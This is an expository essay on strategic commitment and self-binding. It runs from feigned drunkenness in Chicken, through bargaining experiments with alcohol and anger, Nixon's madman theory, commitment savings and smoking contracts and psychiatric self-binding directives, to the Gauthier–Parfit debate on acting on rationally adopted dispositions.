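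All this makes pretending to be drunk attractive. Kahn's definition allows for it, since the expectation of irrational conduct can be as useful as the conduct itself, and a New Statesman article on Chicken mentions feigned drunkenness as a temptation in the game. Someone who pretends avoids the headache and the unprovoked fights. He gets 10 if the challenger believes him. If she doesn't, he yields and gets 4, so he never does worse than he would by appearing sober.

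But the challenger can work this out too. Suppose that real drunks always fight when challenged and actors always yield. Leaving unprovoked fights aside, she will hold back only while more than a third of the apparent drunks she meets are genuine. Because acting drunk is easy, there may soon be too many actors for a staggering walk to deter her. Schelling observed in another context that it is easier to prove something true than something false, which is a reason to really drink. A genuine drunk can offer a blood test. The bottles thrown from the car might have held cold tea, but a father who has taken the drug can pass a test that few actors would pass.

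### Why promises need a clearer head

The early farmer in Hume's story stays at home because he compares the 6 he would get by returning the help with the 10 he gets by not returning it. Getting drunk might stop him making the comparison, but it would also make him worse at farm work. The late farmer will help first only if he thinks he has a better than 40 per cent chance of getting useful help in return. Suppose that drink made the early farmer certain to turn up but fit to work only one time in three. The late farmer would then expect a third of 10, minus the 4 he loses by helping, or about −0.67, so he would do better to work alone.

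Refusing to open a safe takes no skill. Fighting takes some, since the defender has to be awake and able to find his opponent, but a successful threat never has to be carried out, so the drinker's clumsiness will seldom matter. A promise does have to be performed, the person relying on it usually wants it performed well, and it may fall due much later. The early farmer would have to stay irrational for the week between the two harvests, or make himself irrational again when he no longer had any reason to.

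The contrast is less sharp for promises not to do something, because being unable to do it can guarantee that the promise is kept. Schelling's kidnapper and prisoner wanted to guarantee that the prisoner would never inform on his captor. A drug that made the prisoner forget the kidnapper's face would work, and the prisoner would be glad to take it. Parfit's father gives the robber a weak version of this guarantee by becoming a man who will not remember a number plate. When Caesar burned the letters sent to Pompey, he gave a stronger one to everybody who had written them, because he could not punish men for letters he had never read.

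To help someone keep a promise to do something difficult, an induced passion would have to leave his abilities intact. If the early farmer could make himself feel overwhelming gratitude towards his neighbour, he might work as well as ever and never think of the 10 he was giving up. The gratitude would have to last for a week and be strong enough to outweigh a gain of 4. It would also have to be limited to the neighbour, because a man who felt generous towards everyone might give away his own harvest as well. Whisky is too indiscriminate for this, since the farmer would have to lose his judgement about one comparison but keep it about the weather, the tools and everything else the harvest depends on.

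## Do drunk, angry or seemingly mad bargainers do better?

Getting drunk, getting angry or seeming mad on purpose can help a bargainer only if it makes him tougher, his opponent concedes because of it, and he ends up with more than he would have otherwise. Researchers have tested parts of this with beer, vodka, displays of anger and the history of international crises. They have fairly good evidence that drink makes people refuse bad offers, some evidence that people concede to anger, and much less evidence that the impaired bargainer ends up with more.

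### Drinkers turn down more money

In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If he rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who rejects an offer is much like a defender who fights, since he accepts a loss to make the other person lose too.

Morewedge, Krishnamurti and Ariely (2014), in *Focused on fairness*, had drunk and sober people play ten rounds of a modified version of the game. In one study, participants had chosen how much to drink. In the other, the researchers decided at random who would drink, so the results could not simply reflect differences between people who choose to drink and people who don't. In both studies, drinkers rejected unfair offers more often than sober players did, but were just as generous when making proposals.

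*Economists are studying drunk people, to find out about their inner selves* (Martin, 2009) reprints a New York Times item about an early version of this research. The researchers took a "data truck" to a strip of bars in Pittsburgh to find people drunker than they could ethically make anyone in a laboratory. Most people reject offers of less than 30 per cent of the total. The drinkers were less likely than sober players to accept less than half.

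The researchers wanted to know why anyone rejects free money. A responder might be calculating that a refusal now will bring better offers later, or he might be angry. Alcohol tends to narrow attention to whatever is most prominent, so a calculating responder should forget his long-term plan when drunk and accept the money. Because the drinkers refused more often, the researchers concluded that anger was the main motive.

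*The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* reports similar evidence from experiments with a game in which a responder who rejects an offer loses his own share while the proposer keeps his. Between 30 and 40 per cent of responders still rejected unfair offers, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the ordinary game. The rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the refusal, so those responders could not have been trying to teach anybody a lesson.

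Drink is one of several conditions that make people refuse unfair offers. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* lists others from earlier experiments, including lack of sleep and having to decide quickly. It also cites a finding that responders accept unfair offers more often after a ten-minute delay than when they answer at once, so a challenger may be able to wait out the defender's rage.

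Being tougher doesn't help a responder if the proposer doesn't know about it. Suppose that two people are splitting $100, and that sober responders accept $30 but drunk ones accept nothing below $50. A proposer who thinks everyone is sober offers $30, so a drunk responder rejects it and gets nothing. A proposer who knows the responder is drunk offers $50. If he can't tell who is drunk but knows how common drunk responders are, he does better to offer everyone $50 once they make up more than about 29 per cent of responders. Morewedge and colleagues studied how drunk people behave, so their results support the claim that drunk responders are tougher, but don't show whether a proposer would pay more to someone he could see was drunk.

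Alcohol doesn't make people tougher in every kind of game. Bregu, Deck and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Alcohol Use on Economic Decision Making*, gave 41 people enough vodka and tonic to bring them to about the American drink-driving limit. Another 41 drank plain tonic from cups wiped with vodka. The researchers paired each drinker with a sober player without telling either of them. Players with more alcohol in their blood cooperated more, and they were more generous when they could simply decide how much to give away. But *Alcohol unleashes homo economicus by inhibiting cooperation* (2021) found, in an experiment with 128 people, that drinking made them less cooperative. Bregu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which drinkers gave less to good causes. A defender who drinks to become fiercer might therefore become more generous instead.

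### What happens to the drinker's partner

Real negotiations involve more than accepting or rejecting a single offer. Schweitzer and Gomberg (2001), in *The Impact of Alcohol on Negotiator Behavior*, asked business students to play an employer and a recruitment agent negotiating five terms of a job offer. Students earned a dollar for every 10 points, and got 50 points if they reached no deal. Some combinations of terms were better for both sides than others, so a pair could increase their combined points as well as compete for them.

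In the first experiment, with 42 students, either both partners drank beer or both drank soda. In the second, with 50 students, one partner drank beer and the other drank a non-alcoholic beer that tasters had found hard to tell from the real thing. The researchers told neither partner who had drunk alcohol. They even left the breathalyser uncleared between tests, so that sober students would also see a positive reading. Average scores were as follows:

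| Who drank alcohol | Pairs | Agent | Employer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 80.2 | 91.9 | 172.1 |
| Employer only | 13 | 73.9 | 85.9 | 159.8 |
| Agent only | 12 | 78.3 | 80.1 | 158.4 |
| Both | 11 | 87.4 | 75.6 | 163.0 |

A student who drank while his partner stayed sober scored slightly lower than his counterpart in an all-sober pair, though the difference could have been chance; the sober partner's loss was clearer. When only the agent drank, the agent lost about 2 points and the employer about 12. The agent's share of the total rose from 47 to 49 per cent, but the total fell enough to leave him with fewer points.

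*Can Alcohol Help You With Negotiations?*, from INSEAD Knowledge, raises the possibility that the drinkers intimidated their partners, or that sober partners who could not reason with them preferred a poor deal to none. That would be Schelling's mechanism. But the students did not notice this. When asked who had made most of the concessions, both drinkers and sober partners rated the two sides as about equal. Sober students also felt almost as drunk as the drinkers did (3.2 against 3.9 on an 11-point scale), so they had little reason to think they were facing someone in an unusual state.

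Recordings of the second experiment suggest a simpler explanation. Drinkers were more likely to be the first to use insults, bluffs and other aggressive tactics. Twelve of the 25 drinkers claimed they could go no further, compared with seven of the sober students. This is the claim the house buyer had to make believable with a bet. Three drinkers and one sober student threatened to walk out. Drinkers also made more mistakes, such as proposing a starting date that was bad for their own side. Each aggressive tactic an agent used was associated with a loss of about 4 points for the employer but no reliable gain for the agent. The employer did better when the agent made mistakes.

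These results are fragile because the all-sober pairs came from the first experiment and the mixed pairs from the second, so something other than alcohol may explain part of the difference. The drinkers in the mixed pairs were also only mildly drunk, with about half the blood alcohol of those in the first experiment. A student's role may have mattered more than drinking. INSEAD Knowledge reports that drinking lowered the drinker's score by 10.8 points and his partner's by 16.4, but in Schweitzer and Gomberg's statistical model those figures apply only to employers. For agents, the model implies a gain of about 1 point from drinking and a loss of about 4 from having a partner who drank.

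Schweitzer and Gomberg suggest that alcohol might help a negotiator strategically by making him less able to concede. Their experiments could not test this, because an opponent has to know about the impairment before he can adjust to it. To test it directly, researchers could pair sober negotiators with drunk ones, tell only some of the sober negotiators that their partner was drunk, and compare the concessions the two groups made.

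Outside the laboratory, people often use drink to weaken the other side. Schweitzer and Gomberg mention a property investor who drank wine during a negotiation and agreed to sell a property for half its value, and American generals who gave away secrets after drinking with Soviet generals during arms-control talks. INSEAD Knowledge describes Korean farmers who brought soju, a strong spirit, to every meeting with an environment ministry official, who ended up in hospital with liver problems.

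Some people also drink together because it helps them agree. Au and Zhang's *Deal or No Deal?* (2016) found that moderate drinking made bargaining more efficient when the two sides had private information. This benefit has little to do with making a threat credible.

### People often give way to anger

Anger is better suited than mild drunkenness to testing whether opponents give way, because opponents can usually see it. *Get mad and get more than even* (Sinaceur and Tiedens, 2006) reports two experiments. In the first, participants read about a negotiator who was either angry or not. In the second, pairs negotiated face to face after the researchers had advised one person in each pair to show either anger or no emotion. In both experiments, people conceded more to an angry negotiator, but only if they had poor alternatives to a deal. The second experiment suggested that they conceded more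 because they thought the angry person was tougher.

The condition about alternatives fits the demand game. If the challenger could take an equally good strip of territory elsewhere, she would respond to the defender's anger by going there. That suits a defender who wants to be left alone, but an angry seller would lose the sale.

An opponent might concede because anger shows how much the other person wants something, or because an angry person may do something foolish. Andrade and Ho found signs of the second reason in a study that strategy+business summarised in *Get More by Getting Mad*. According to innovations-report's *Don't Worry, be Angry*, most responders in their experiment chose to let the proposer know that they were angry, and proposers then made more generous offers. The researchers reasoned that an exaggerated display of anger makes a proposer fear an irrational rejection,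 which would leave both sides with nothing. This is closer to what Schelling had in mind than any of the alcohol experiments, because the angry person gains from his opponent's doubt that he will take the money.

It also revives the problem of the actor who pretends to be drunk. Côté, Hideg and van Kleef (2013), in *The Consequences of Faking Anger in Negotiations*, compared people who faked anger with people who made themselves feel the anger they showed. Compared with people who showed no emotion, those who faked anger faced higher demands because their opponents trusted them less, while those who felt it faced lower demands because they seemed tougher. A bargainer who is a poor actor therefore has a reason to get really angry, just as the defender had a reason to really drink.

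Real anger is harder to direct in bargaining. In *The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining*, participants offered an average of $2.85 to a person from an earlier task meant to provoke them and $4.06 to someone else. Participants the researchers asked to think about the provocation differently made fairer offers than those who distracted themselves. Anger can therefore make a proposer less generous, and he can lose that anger by rethinking the provocation before it helps him.

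Opponents also punish anger they consider excessive or improper. *When Is Anger Persuasive, And When Is It Just Off-Putting?* (Rice Business) reports research by Hajo Adam and Jeanne Brett in which some anger worked better than none but too much caused problems. *Cultural Reactions to Anger Expression can Affect Negotiation Outcomes* (Association for Psychological Science) describes experiments in which Asian and Asian American participants conceded less to an angry opponent than to an unemotional one. When the researchers told them beforehand that expressing anger was acceptable, they conceded more. European Americans became less willing to concede when they heard that it was unacceptable. An opponent who sees anger as a breach of the rules may want to punish it even if doing so leaves them worse off, and then neither side is acting sensibly.

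An angry bargainer who wins concessions may still not be better off. According to a British Psychological Society summary of their findings, Sinaceur and Tiedens warned that expressing anger can make a person feel it and that others may not want to negotiate with him again. They thought the tactic best suited to short negotiations between people who will not meet again. *Anger and Moral Emotions in Negotiation* reports three studies in which people who expressed anger strategically, in writing or aloud, came away with a worse view of the negotiation. These drawbacks may be smaller than the gain in a single sale, but they could easily outweigh it in a long business relationship.

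### The madman theory

Leaders can try the same tactic with far more at stake. In his memoir *The Ends of Power* (1978), H. R. Haldeman, Richard Nixon's chief of staff, recalled Nixon explaining what he called the "madman theory". Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that his hatred of communism might drive him to do anything to end the war, including using nuclear weapons, so that they would hurry to make peace. For this to work, they only had to think that he might be mad.

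In October 1969 Nixon ordered American nuclear forces to a higher state of readiness. He hoped that the Soviet Union would notice, fear that he was losing patience, and press North Vietnam to make concessions. Late that month, B-52 bombers armed with nuclear weapons flew patrols in the far north. The administration kept the alert secret from the American public and did not tell the Soviet government what it was for.

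Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judged the operation ineffective and dangerous. The Soviet Union did not deliver the help that Nixon wanted, and the war went on for more than three years. This was partly because the other side has to understand a commitment as well as see it. Soviet officers could observe bombers and ships, but nothing about them indicated a connection to Vietnam, and the Soviet Union's border conflict with China at the time might have suggested other explanations. The alert is also a poor test of whether seeming mad works, because Soviet leaders may have concluded that Nixon was bluffing, or may never have connected the alert with his temper.

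In *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), the political scientist Roseanne McManus asked which kinds of apparent madness might help a leader. She distinguished between leaders who seem to pursue extreme preferences rationally and leaders who seem not to weigh consequences at all, and between seeming mad about one issue and seeming mad in general. Using the cases of Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi, she argued that the most useful reputation is for extreme preferences about a particular issue.

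This fits the demand game, where a defender who seems irrational about everything deters less well than one who cares intensely about a single strip of territory. The challenger may even decide to get rid of the first defender while she can.

McManus followed this with a statistical study, *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), which used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness. She found that such a reputation made leaders worse at deterring challenges in general and sometimes hurt them in crises, though it could help under certain conditions. Leaders do not acquire reputations at random, so a reckless leader may attract challenges because of what he has done rather than because people think he is mad. The study is still evidence against the idea that looking mad deters challenges.

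Survey experiments avoid that difficulty by varying only how the leader appears, although respondents reading about an invented crisis have nothing at stake. Joshua Schwartz (2023) ran five such experiments for *Madman or Mad Genius?* He found that seeming mad gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, more than most earlier research had found, but also lost him significant support at home. That loss could undo the foreign gains, since an adversary who expects a leader's own public to restrain or remove him has less reason to give way.

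## What can binding oneself do against one's own later wishes, and where does it fail?

In the *Odyssey*, sailors who hear the Sirens sing steer towards them and die on their beach. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses and tells him to stop his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to hear the song himself, the crew should first tie him to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begs to be released.

The wax protects the rowers by keeping them from hearing the Sirens. The rope leaves Ulysses tempted but unable to act, and his order to ignore his begging cancels his authority over the crew before he can misuse it. He could also have survived by putting wax in his own ears, but he would have missed the song.

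The drunk driver in Chicken causes his own lapse because he expects to gain from it, whereas Ulysses expects a lapse he doesn't want and protects his earlier judgement from it. Seneca described an everyday version of Ulysses' precaution, in which people who know they get rowdy when drunk tell their servants to take them home from the party.

### Present bias

Most people who break a resolution have not heard any Sirens. Economists often explain their lapses by present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever comes immediately. In the simplest version, a person counts an immediate reward in full and multiplies all later rewards by a factor β (beta) between 0 and 1:

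value now = immediate reward + β × (sum of later rewards)

Suppose that β is 0.5 and that a man can have either 10 on day 1 or 15 on day 2.

| | Value of 10 on day 1 | Value of 15 on day 2 | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen from day 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Seen from day 1 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |

On day 0 he plans to wait for the larger reward of 15. On day 1 the smaller reward is immediate, so he no longer halves its value, and he takes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* cites experiments suggesting that people and other animals often reverse their preferences like this. Its example is someone who always intends to save for retirement but, whenever she could save, prefers one more small indulgence first.

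The man can solve his problem on day 0 by agreeing to pay a penalty of more than 2.5 if he takes the 10. With a penalty of 3, taking the 10 is worth 7 to him on day 1, so he waits, gets 15 and pays nothing. The penalty must be due as soon as he takes the 10. If it were not due until day 2, he would halve it too, so it would have to be more than 5.

A compulsory delay would work without any penalty. If he had to give a day's notice before taking the 10, he would have to decide on day 0, when he prefers the 15. Schelling, in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980), describes people who let themselves smoke only if they decide to a fixed number of hours beforehand. They rarely decide to smoke, and when they do, they almost always change their minds before the time is up.

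To choose the right penalty, the man has to know how biased he is. Suppose his factor is 0.5 but he believes it is 0.6. He then expects the 15 to be worth 9 to him on day 1, so any penalty above 1 looks sufficient, and he accepts a penalty of 2. When day 1 comes, waiting is worth only 7.5 to him, while taking the 10 is worth 8 even after the penalty. He takes the 10, pays the penalty, and ends up with 8, although he would have had 10 without the contract.

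He loses money because he knows he has a weakness but underestimates it. If he had known that his factor was 0.5, he would have seen that a penalty of 2 was useless. If he had thought the factor was above two thirds, he would have expected to wait without a contract.

He could allow for this by agreeing to a penalty of 50, but an emergency might then force him to take the money on day 1 and pay the penalty. The contract gains him 5 if there is no emergency and costs him the penalty if there is one. If the chance of an emergency is *r*, the contract is worth signing on day 0 only if 5(1 − *r*) is more than *r* times the penalty. This means *r* must be below about 62 per cent for a penalty of 3, and below about 9 per cent for a penalty of 50.

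Schelling doubted that impatience explains every lapse. For it to explain why someone furiously scratches a rash, that person would have to discount the future by 100 per cent an hour or even a minute. And someone who breaks a resolution to run three miles every morning may have forgotten, when making it, how unpleasant running is.

### Trials with savers, smokers and drinkers

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), tested a savings account at a rural bank in the Philippines. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, but clients chose a date or an amount and could not withdraw their money until they reached it. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and decided at random who would receive an offer. The bank offered the account to 710 people, and 202 opened one.

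After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients assigned to receive the offer than among those the bank had left alone. This extra growth was about 81 per cent of their starting savings. But half of the new accounts contained only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, and the difference in average growth was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard. The bank also visited a third group to encourage saving without offering the account, and the average difference between that group and the clients assigned the offer could have been due to chance.

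The results are clearer for the share of clients who increased their savings by over a fifth, a measure that a few large savers cannot distort. That share was about 10 percentage points higher among clients assigned to receive the offer than among those left alone, and about 6 points higher than among those who had only received encouragement.

Before making the offer, the researchers asked clients to choose between hypothetical sums paid at different times. Women whose answers showed present bias were about 16 points more likely to open the account, while for men the difference was small and could have been chance. Ashraf and colleagues also considered whether clients wanted to protect their money from their families. A client with a locked account can truthfully tell a cousin who wants a loan that the bank won't release the money. She would then be binding herself to resist pressure from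 others, like a negotiator bound by statute, and might have no problem with self-control.

Smoking is a more direct test because the smoker has to resist a temptation of his own. For *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman recruited 2,000 smokers in the same part of the Philippines. The bank offered 781 of them a contract under which they paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. Only 83 signed. By the end, the average signer had deposited about 550 pesos, roughly what he would have spent on cigarettes in that time.

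The researchers gave everyone a surprise test after a year, when nobody still had money at stake. Smokers offered the contract were between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those who were not, depending on how the researchers counted people they could not test. Between 9 and 15 per cent of the comparison group passed, so this was a large improvement. Even so, 66 per cent of those who signed the contract failed to quit.

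It is less clear that the contract itself helped people quit. In the largest of the trial's three waves, if everyone who took no test counts as a smoker, 11.5 per cent of those offered the contract passed, compared with 8.5 per cent of the comparison group. The pass rate was 18.4 per cent among people who signed and 10.7 per cent among people who declined. Fewer than one in ten had signed, so about two thirds of the 3-point difference came from people who declined. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the offer may have made quitting seem more possible. The difference in that wave could also have been due to chance.

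Most signers also received weekly visits from a bank employee who collected their deposits. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* points out that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money and how much from this regular contact.

The third trial, reported in *Alcohol and Self-Control* (Schilbach 2019), followed 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in India for three weeks. Most were willing to give up substantial amounts of money for financial incentives to stay sober. Drivers randomly given these incentives drank less during the day but about the same amount overall. Schilbach found no evidence that they worked or earned more, but they saved 50 per cent more. The incentives were therefore valuable even though they only changed the time of day when drivers drank. The drivers' willingness to pay is also better evidence that they wanted to be bound than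 signing a free contract would be.

### Bonds that are too weak or too strong

In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), the economist Anett John studied the mistake of the man who thought his factor was 0.6. She offered people in the Philippines a savings account that required regular deposits and let them choose their own penalty for missing them. Savings at the bank rose considerably on average, but 55 per cent of the people who opened an account defaulted and paid the penalty. John concluded that most of them had probably chosen a penalty too small to change their behaviour. People who seemed fully aware of their present bias were less likely to open an account, as one would expect from the example.

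In *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health*, Bai, Handel, Miguel and Rao (2021) offered people with high blood pressure in rural India contracts meant to get them to see a doctor. Many people paid for a contract and then did not go, and the contracts had no measurable effect on visits or health.

Both results raise the question of whether people who sign such contracts understand what they need. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera and colleagues (2022) offered gym members contracts that penalised going too rarely and contracts that penalised going too often. About half of those who accepted the first kind also accepted the second. Hardly anyone can need both, so many must have been confused or felt they ought to say yes. When the researchers gave members information that made them more aware of their own present bias, fewer wanted a contract. The contracts increased exercise, but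 the researchers estimated that they left members worse off overall and that paying people for each visit would have been better.

A weaker device can work better than a forfeit if the person loses little when it fails. In *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices*, Derksen and colleagues (2025) offered HIV tests to men in Malawi. Making an appointment more than doubled the number who came, and a man who missed his appointment faced only embarrassment. Many of the men who put down their own money as a guarantee lost it.

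A commitment can also hold when it should give way. The savings bank in the Philippines let clients withdraw early if they brought a hospital bill, a relative's death certificate or official proof that they were moving away. In the first six months, nobody used these exceptions. They are hard to abuse because someone else has to issue the document, whereas a client who only had to declare an emergency could do so whenever he wanted to spend the money.

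A rule with exceptions is easier to stretch than a total ban. Schelling once allowed himself tobacco only after the evening meal. This worked well until he began arguing about what counted as evening on Thanksgiving afternoon or on a westbound flight across the Atlantic. He also ate token sandwiches after skiing so that he could smoke on the drive home. He concluded that a limit of zero is easier to enforce than a ration because it leaves less to judgement, as a good threat does. The disadvantage of a zero limit is that a single cigarette breaks the whole rule.

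He also noticed that threatening oneself is especially bad when the threat fails. A government that carries out a threat at least hurts its opponent, but a person who stakes his self-respect on a New Year's resolution to quit smoking has only himself to punish. If he breaks the resolution, he may keep smoking for the rest of January and despise himself as well.

### Psychiatric self-binding directives

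Some people ask others to restrain them during a future illness. Bipolar disorder causes episodes of depression and mania. During mania, a person may feel wonderful, spend all his savings and refuse treatment because he sees nothing wrong. While he is well, he can write a self-binding directive asking doctors to treat him when particular signs appear, in hospital if necessary, even if he objects at the time. Ordinary advance directives, by contrast, are usually for patients who cannot express a view. The idea of self-binding during illness goes back at least to Seneca, who mentions people who have learned how badly they behave when they are ill and order others not to obey them then.

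Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, discussed an early American proposal for such a directive. He thought it captured the whole problem of self-binding, but noted that it relied on locking people up and could conflict with constitutional rights that protect many others besides the patient. Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008.

Gergel and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for Endorsing or Rejecting Self-Binding Directives in Bipolar Disorder*, analysed written answers from 565 people in the United Kingdom who said they had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 463 (82 per cent) supported self-binding directives, 37 were ambivalent and 65 rejected them. For 411 of the supporters, the main reason was that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Those who rejected directives worried about how they would work in practice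 and about human rights, and some thought that their views during an episode might also be valid.

The respondents had chosen to take part in an online survey, and most were white women, so the percentages may not hold for patients in general. Approving of a directive is also easier than signing one, let alone living through its enforcement. But many of the respondents had experienced earlier episodes, whereas Ulysses had only Circe's word for what the Sirens would do to him.

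Even with that experience, someone still has to decide when the directive applies. If doctors wait until the illness is unmistakable, the patient may already have lost his job and savings. But if they act at the first sign of high spirits, they may lock up a man who is merely happy and ignore his protests, as the directive requires.

### Which self has authority?

Schelling's lecture opens with a scene from a film of *Moby-Dick*. A whale has bitten off Captain Ahab's leg, and three sailors hold him down while the blacksmith sears the stump with a hot iron. Ahab understands what will happen if they leave the wound alone, but he begs them to stop. Schelling first thought the sailors were obviously right, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked them afterwards.

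Schelling came to doubt that Ahab's thanks afterwards proved anything, since Ahab is not in pain either when he asks to be held down or when he gives thanks. Schelling noticed the same bias in his own views about getting up in the morning. He wrote about the subject only when he was awake, so his writing left out the view of the man who wanted to stay in bed. He could find no way to weigh an hour of agony against the years of life it would save, and decided that he had no calculation to support his siding with the Ahab who wanted to live.

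Schelling gave a milder example from his own childhood. After seeing a film about an Antarctic explorer who had toughened himself against the cold as a boy, he resolved to sleep with one blanket too few. Every night he woke up freezing, cursed his earlier self for removing the blanket and resolved to put it back the next evening. But he made the decision at bedtime, when he was warm again and dreaming of Antarctica, so he always left it off. He said he still did not know whether this would have made him any better at withstanding the cold.

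Elster once suggested that the self that should prevail is the authentic one, typically the self that plans ahead and tries to restrict another that cares only about the moment. This gives the expected answer for Ulysses and for most smokers. But it also favours the warm boy, and people who starve themselves out of vanity over the part of them that occasionally wants a good meal with friends. Schelling had tried to help people escape from regimes like that, and he thought that the self who gives in can be just as ingenious as the self who makes the rules. In his view both selves may be authentic, and then an outsider has to decide how to treat them fairly, as with two different people.

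American law mostly avoids the question by following a person's current wishes. Schelling pointed out that a man can't legally authorise a weight-loss clinic to keep him there after he asks to leave. The law enforces promises to other people, but the recipient can always release the person who made the promise. Someone who makes a promise to himself is both of these people, so he can release himself whenever he likes. The house buyer's bet had a similar weakness, because the third party might sell the buyer a release, but the smoker can release himself for free.

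Schelling considered ways to close this gap. People might give the police a permanent warrant to search their homes for cigarettes, or sign contracts that they could not release the other party from. He also listed dangers. The wrong self might act first and legally protect his right to keep drinking. A man who had sworn off tobacco for ever might learn that he was dying of something else and want to smoke. Someone who had asked the authorities to take away his driving licence might need to drive in an emergency.

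Schelling thought the strongest objection was that other people might force someone to bind himself "voluntarily". A judge in Los Angeles had offered a woman convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of six months in jail if she agreed to sterilisation. Schelling also asked who would believe that couples had chosen freely if they could give up the right to divorce when applying for a marriage licence. He still thought the law might cautiously experiment with a few such arrangements. He expected it to take years or generations to get them right, and considered private arrangements less dangerous than ones the government enforced.

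Elster did much to make Ulysses the standard example of self-binding, but he later argued in *Ulysses Unbound* that it is often misleading to describe a constitution as a nation tying itself to the mast. That comparison is common, and Spinoza had already made a similar one between Ulysses and kings who tell their judges to uphold the law even against the king's own orders. But the people who write a constitution are usually trying to bind others, such as political opponents and later generations, who never asked to be bound. Ulysses could also rely on a crew who would not untie him, while a society that wants to escape from its constitution has nobody outside it to hold it back.

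## If it is rational to make oneself irrational, is it rational to act on the result?

Suppose the defender in the demand game has turned himself into a man who fights, and nine challengers in ten can see this and stay away. He can expect 8 instead of 4, as with a commitment that one challenger in ten misses, so he did well to change. Then a challenger who can't see the change makes her demand. He is sober, has no bet to lose, and could either fight, which would get him −10, or yield, which would still get him 4.

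David Gauthier argued in a 1984 article on nuclear deterrence that it is rational for a man who has made himself a fighter to fight, because this was the best disposition for him to have. Gauthier held that an act is rational if it comes from the best disposition, even if another act would now serve the person better. In *Reasons and Persons*, published the same year, Parfit argued that it could be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. His first example was the father who takes the drug in front of the robber. He returned to the dispute in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, which he finished in 1994. Both philosophers agree that the defender should make himself a fighter if he can, but they disagree about whether he should then fight when the tenth challenger arrives.

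### From the disposition to the act

Gauthier worked with a case that another philosopher, Gregory Kavka, had made famous. A nuclear power will probably suffer an all-out attack unless it sincerely intends to retaliate. Its government wants only to keep the total harm to everyone as small as possible. Forming the intention will probably prevent the attack, so it serves that aim. Retaliating after an attack would not serve it, because it would only kill more people. In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) reconstructs Gauthier's reasoning roughly as follows:

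1. Forming the intention to retaliate serves the government's aim better than not forming it, so it is rational to form it.
2. Nobody can rationally intend to do something that it would be irrational to do.
3. Retaliating must therefore be rational, even though it will do only harm.

MacIntosh objects that this sounds like arguing that something must be true because it would be useful if it were. The argument also works equally well in reverse. If retaliating is irrational, as it seems to be, then by step 2 nobody can rationally intend it, so step 1 is false.

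Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it, because he thought that a rational person chooses what kind of chooser to be. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared a straightforward maximizer, who picks whatever will serve him best each time he has a choice, with a constrained maximizer, who keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people like himself and otherwise looks after his own interests. The constrained maximizer can expect to do better, because other people can partly see what he is like and will make agreements with him that they would refuse a straightforward maximizer. *Glaucon's Problem*, a discussion of the book, quotes Gauthier as saying that a rational man "chooses, on utility-maximizing grounds, not to make further choices on those grounds".

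Gauthier held that if it was rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it, provided that nothing has happened that the person did not allow for when he adopted it. MacIntosh calls this the Inheritance Principle. When the defender made himself a fighter, he knew that one challenger in ten would make her demand anyway, and he included the −10 when he worked out that he could expect 8. Gauthier thought that weighing the −10 again when she arrives would be double counting.

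According to MacIntosh, the philosopher Mark Vorobej found a flaw in this. Before the demand, being a fighter gave the defender a nine-in-ten chance of 10. Once she has made it, being a fighter is certain to get him −10, while being a man who yields would get him 4. If he now asks Gauthier's own question, which is what disposition it is best to have, the answer is different. Gauthier could reply that it is best to be someone who doesn't ask the question twice, because nobody fears a man who will reconsider. But MacIntosh points out that this reply faces the same difficulty, because after deterrence has failed, it is best to be someone who does ask again.

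Parfit describes the disagreement as between two theories. Under the Self-interest Theory (S), an act is rational if it has the greatest expected benefit for the person who does it. Under Gauthier's theory (G), an act is rational if it results from a disposition that has the greatest expected benefit.

### The fatal coconut

Parfit tested G with a story about a man and a woman alone on a desert island. The woman makes the man work as her slave by threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. Each can read the other's intentions perfectly, and he knows that she always carries out her threats. He cannot escape by killing her, because the bomb will explode unless she regularly dials a secret number. But he can make himself a threat-ignorer, someone who ignores every threat whatever the consequences. She would then have no reason to threaten him, since he would ignore the threat and she would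 have to blow them both up. There is a small risk that she will threaten him anyway, but he will almost certainly be free, so it is rational for him to change.

Then, by bad luck, she forgets for a moment that he has changed, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut he has just picked. He knows that she will do it if he refuses.

Parfit thinks that Gauthier's early statements of his view relied on this principle:

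(A) If a person acquired a disposition because he reasonably believed that doing so would make his life go better, it is rational for him to act on it.

Under (A), the man acts rationally if he keeps the coconut and dies. Gauthier at first accepted this. "We are unmoved," he wrote in *Morals by Agreement*. He later retreated to a weaker principle, under which a person need not stand by a disposition that he knows has failed him:

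(B) If a person has reason to believe that acquiring a disposition has made his life go better, it is rational for him to act on that disposition.

The man no longer has reason to believe this, since the disposition is about to kill him. Under (B) he can therefore hand over the coconut.

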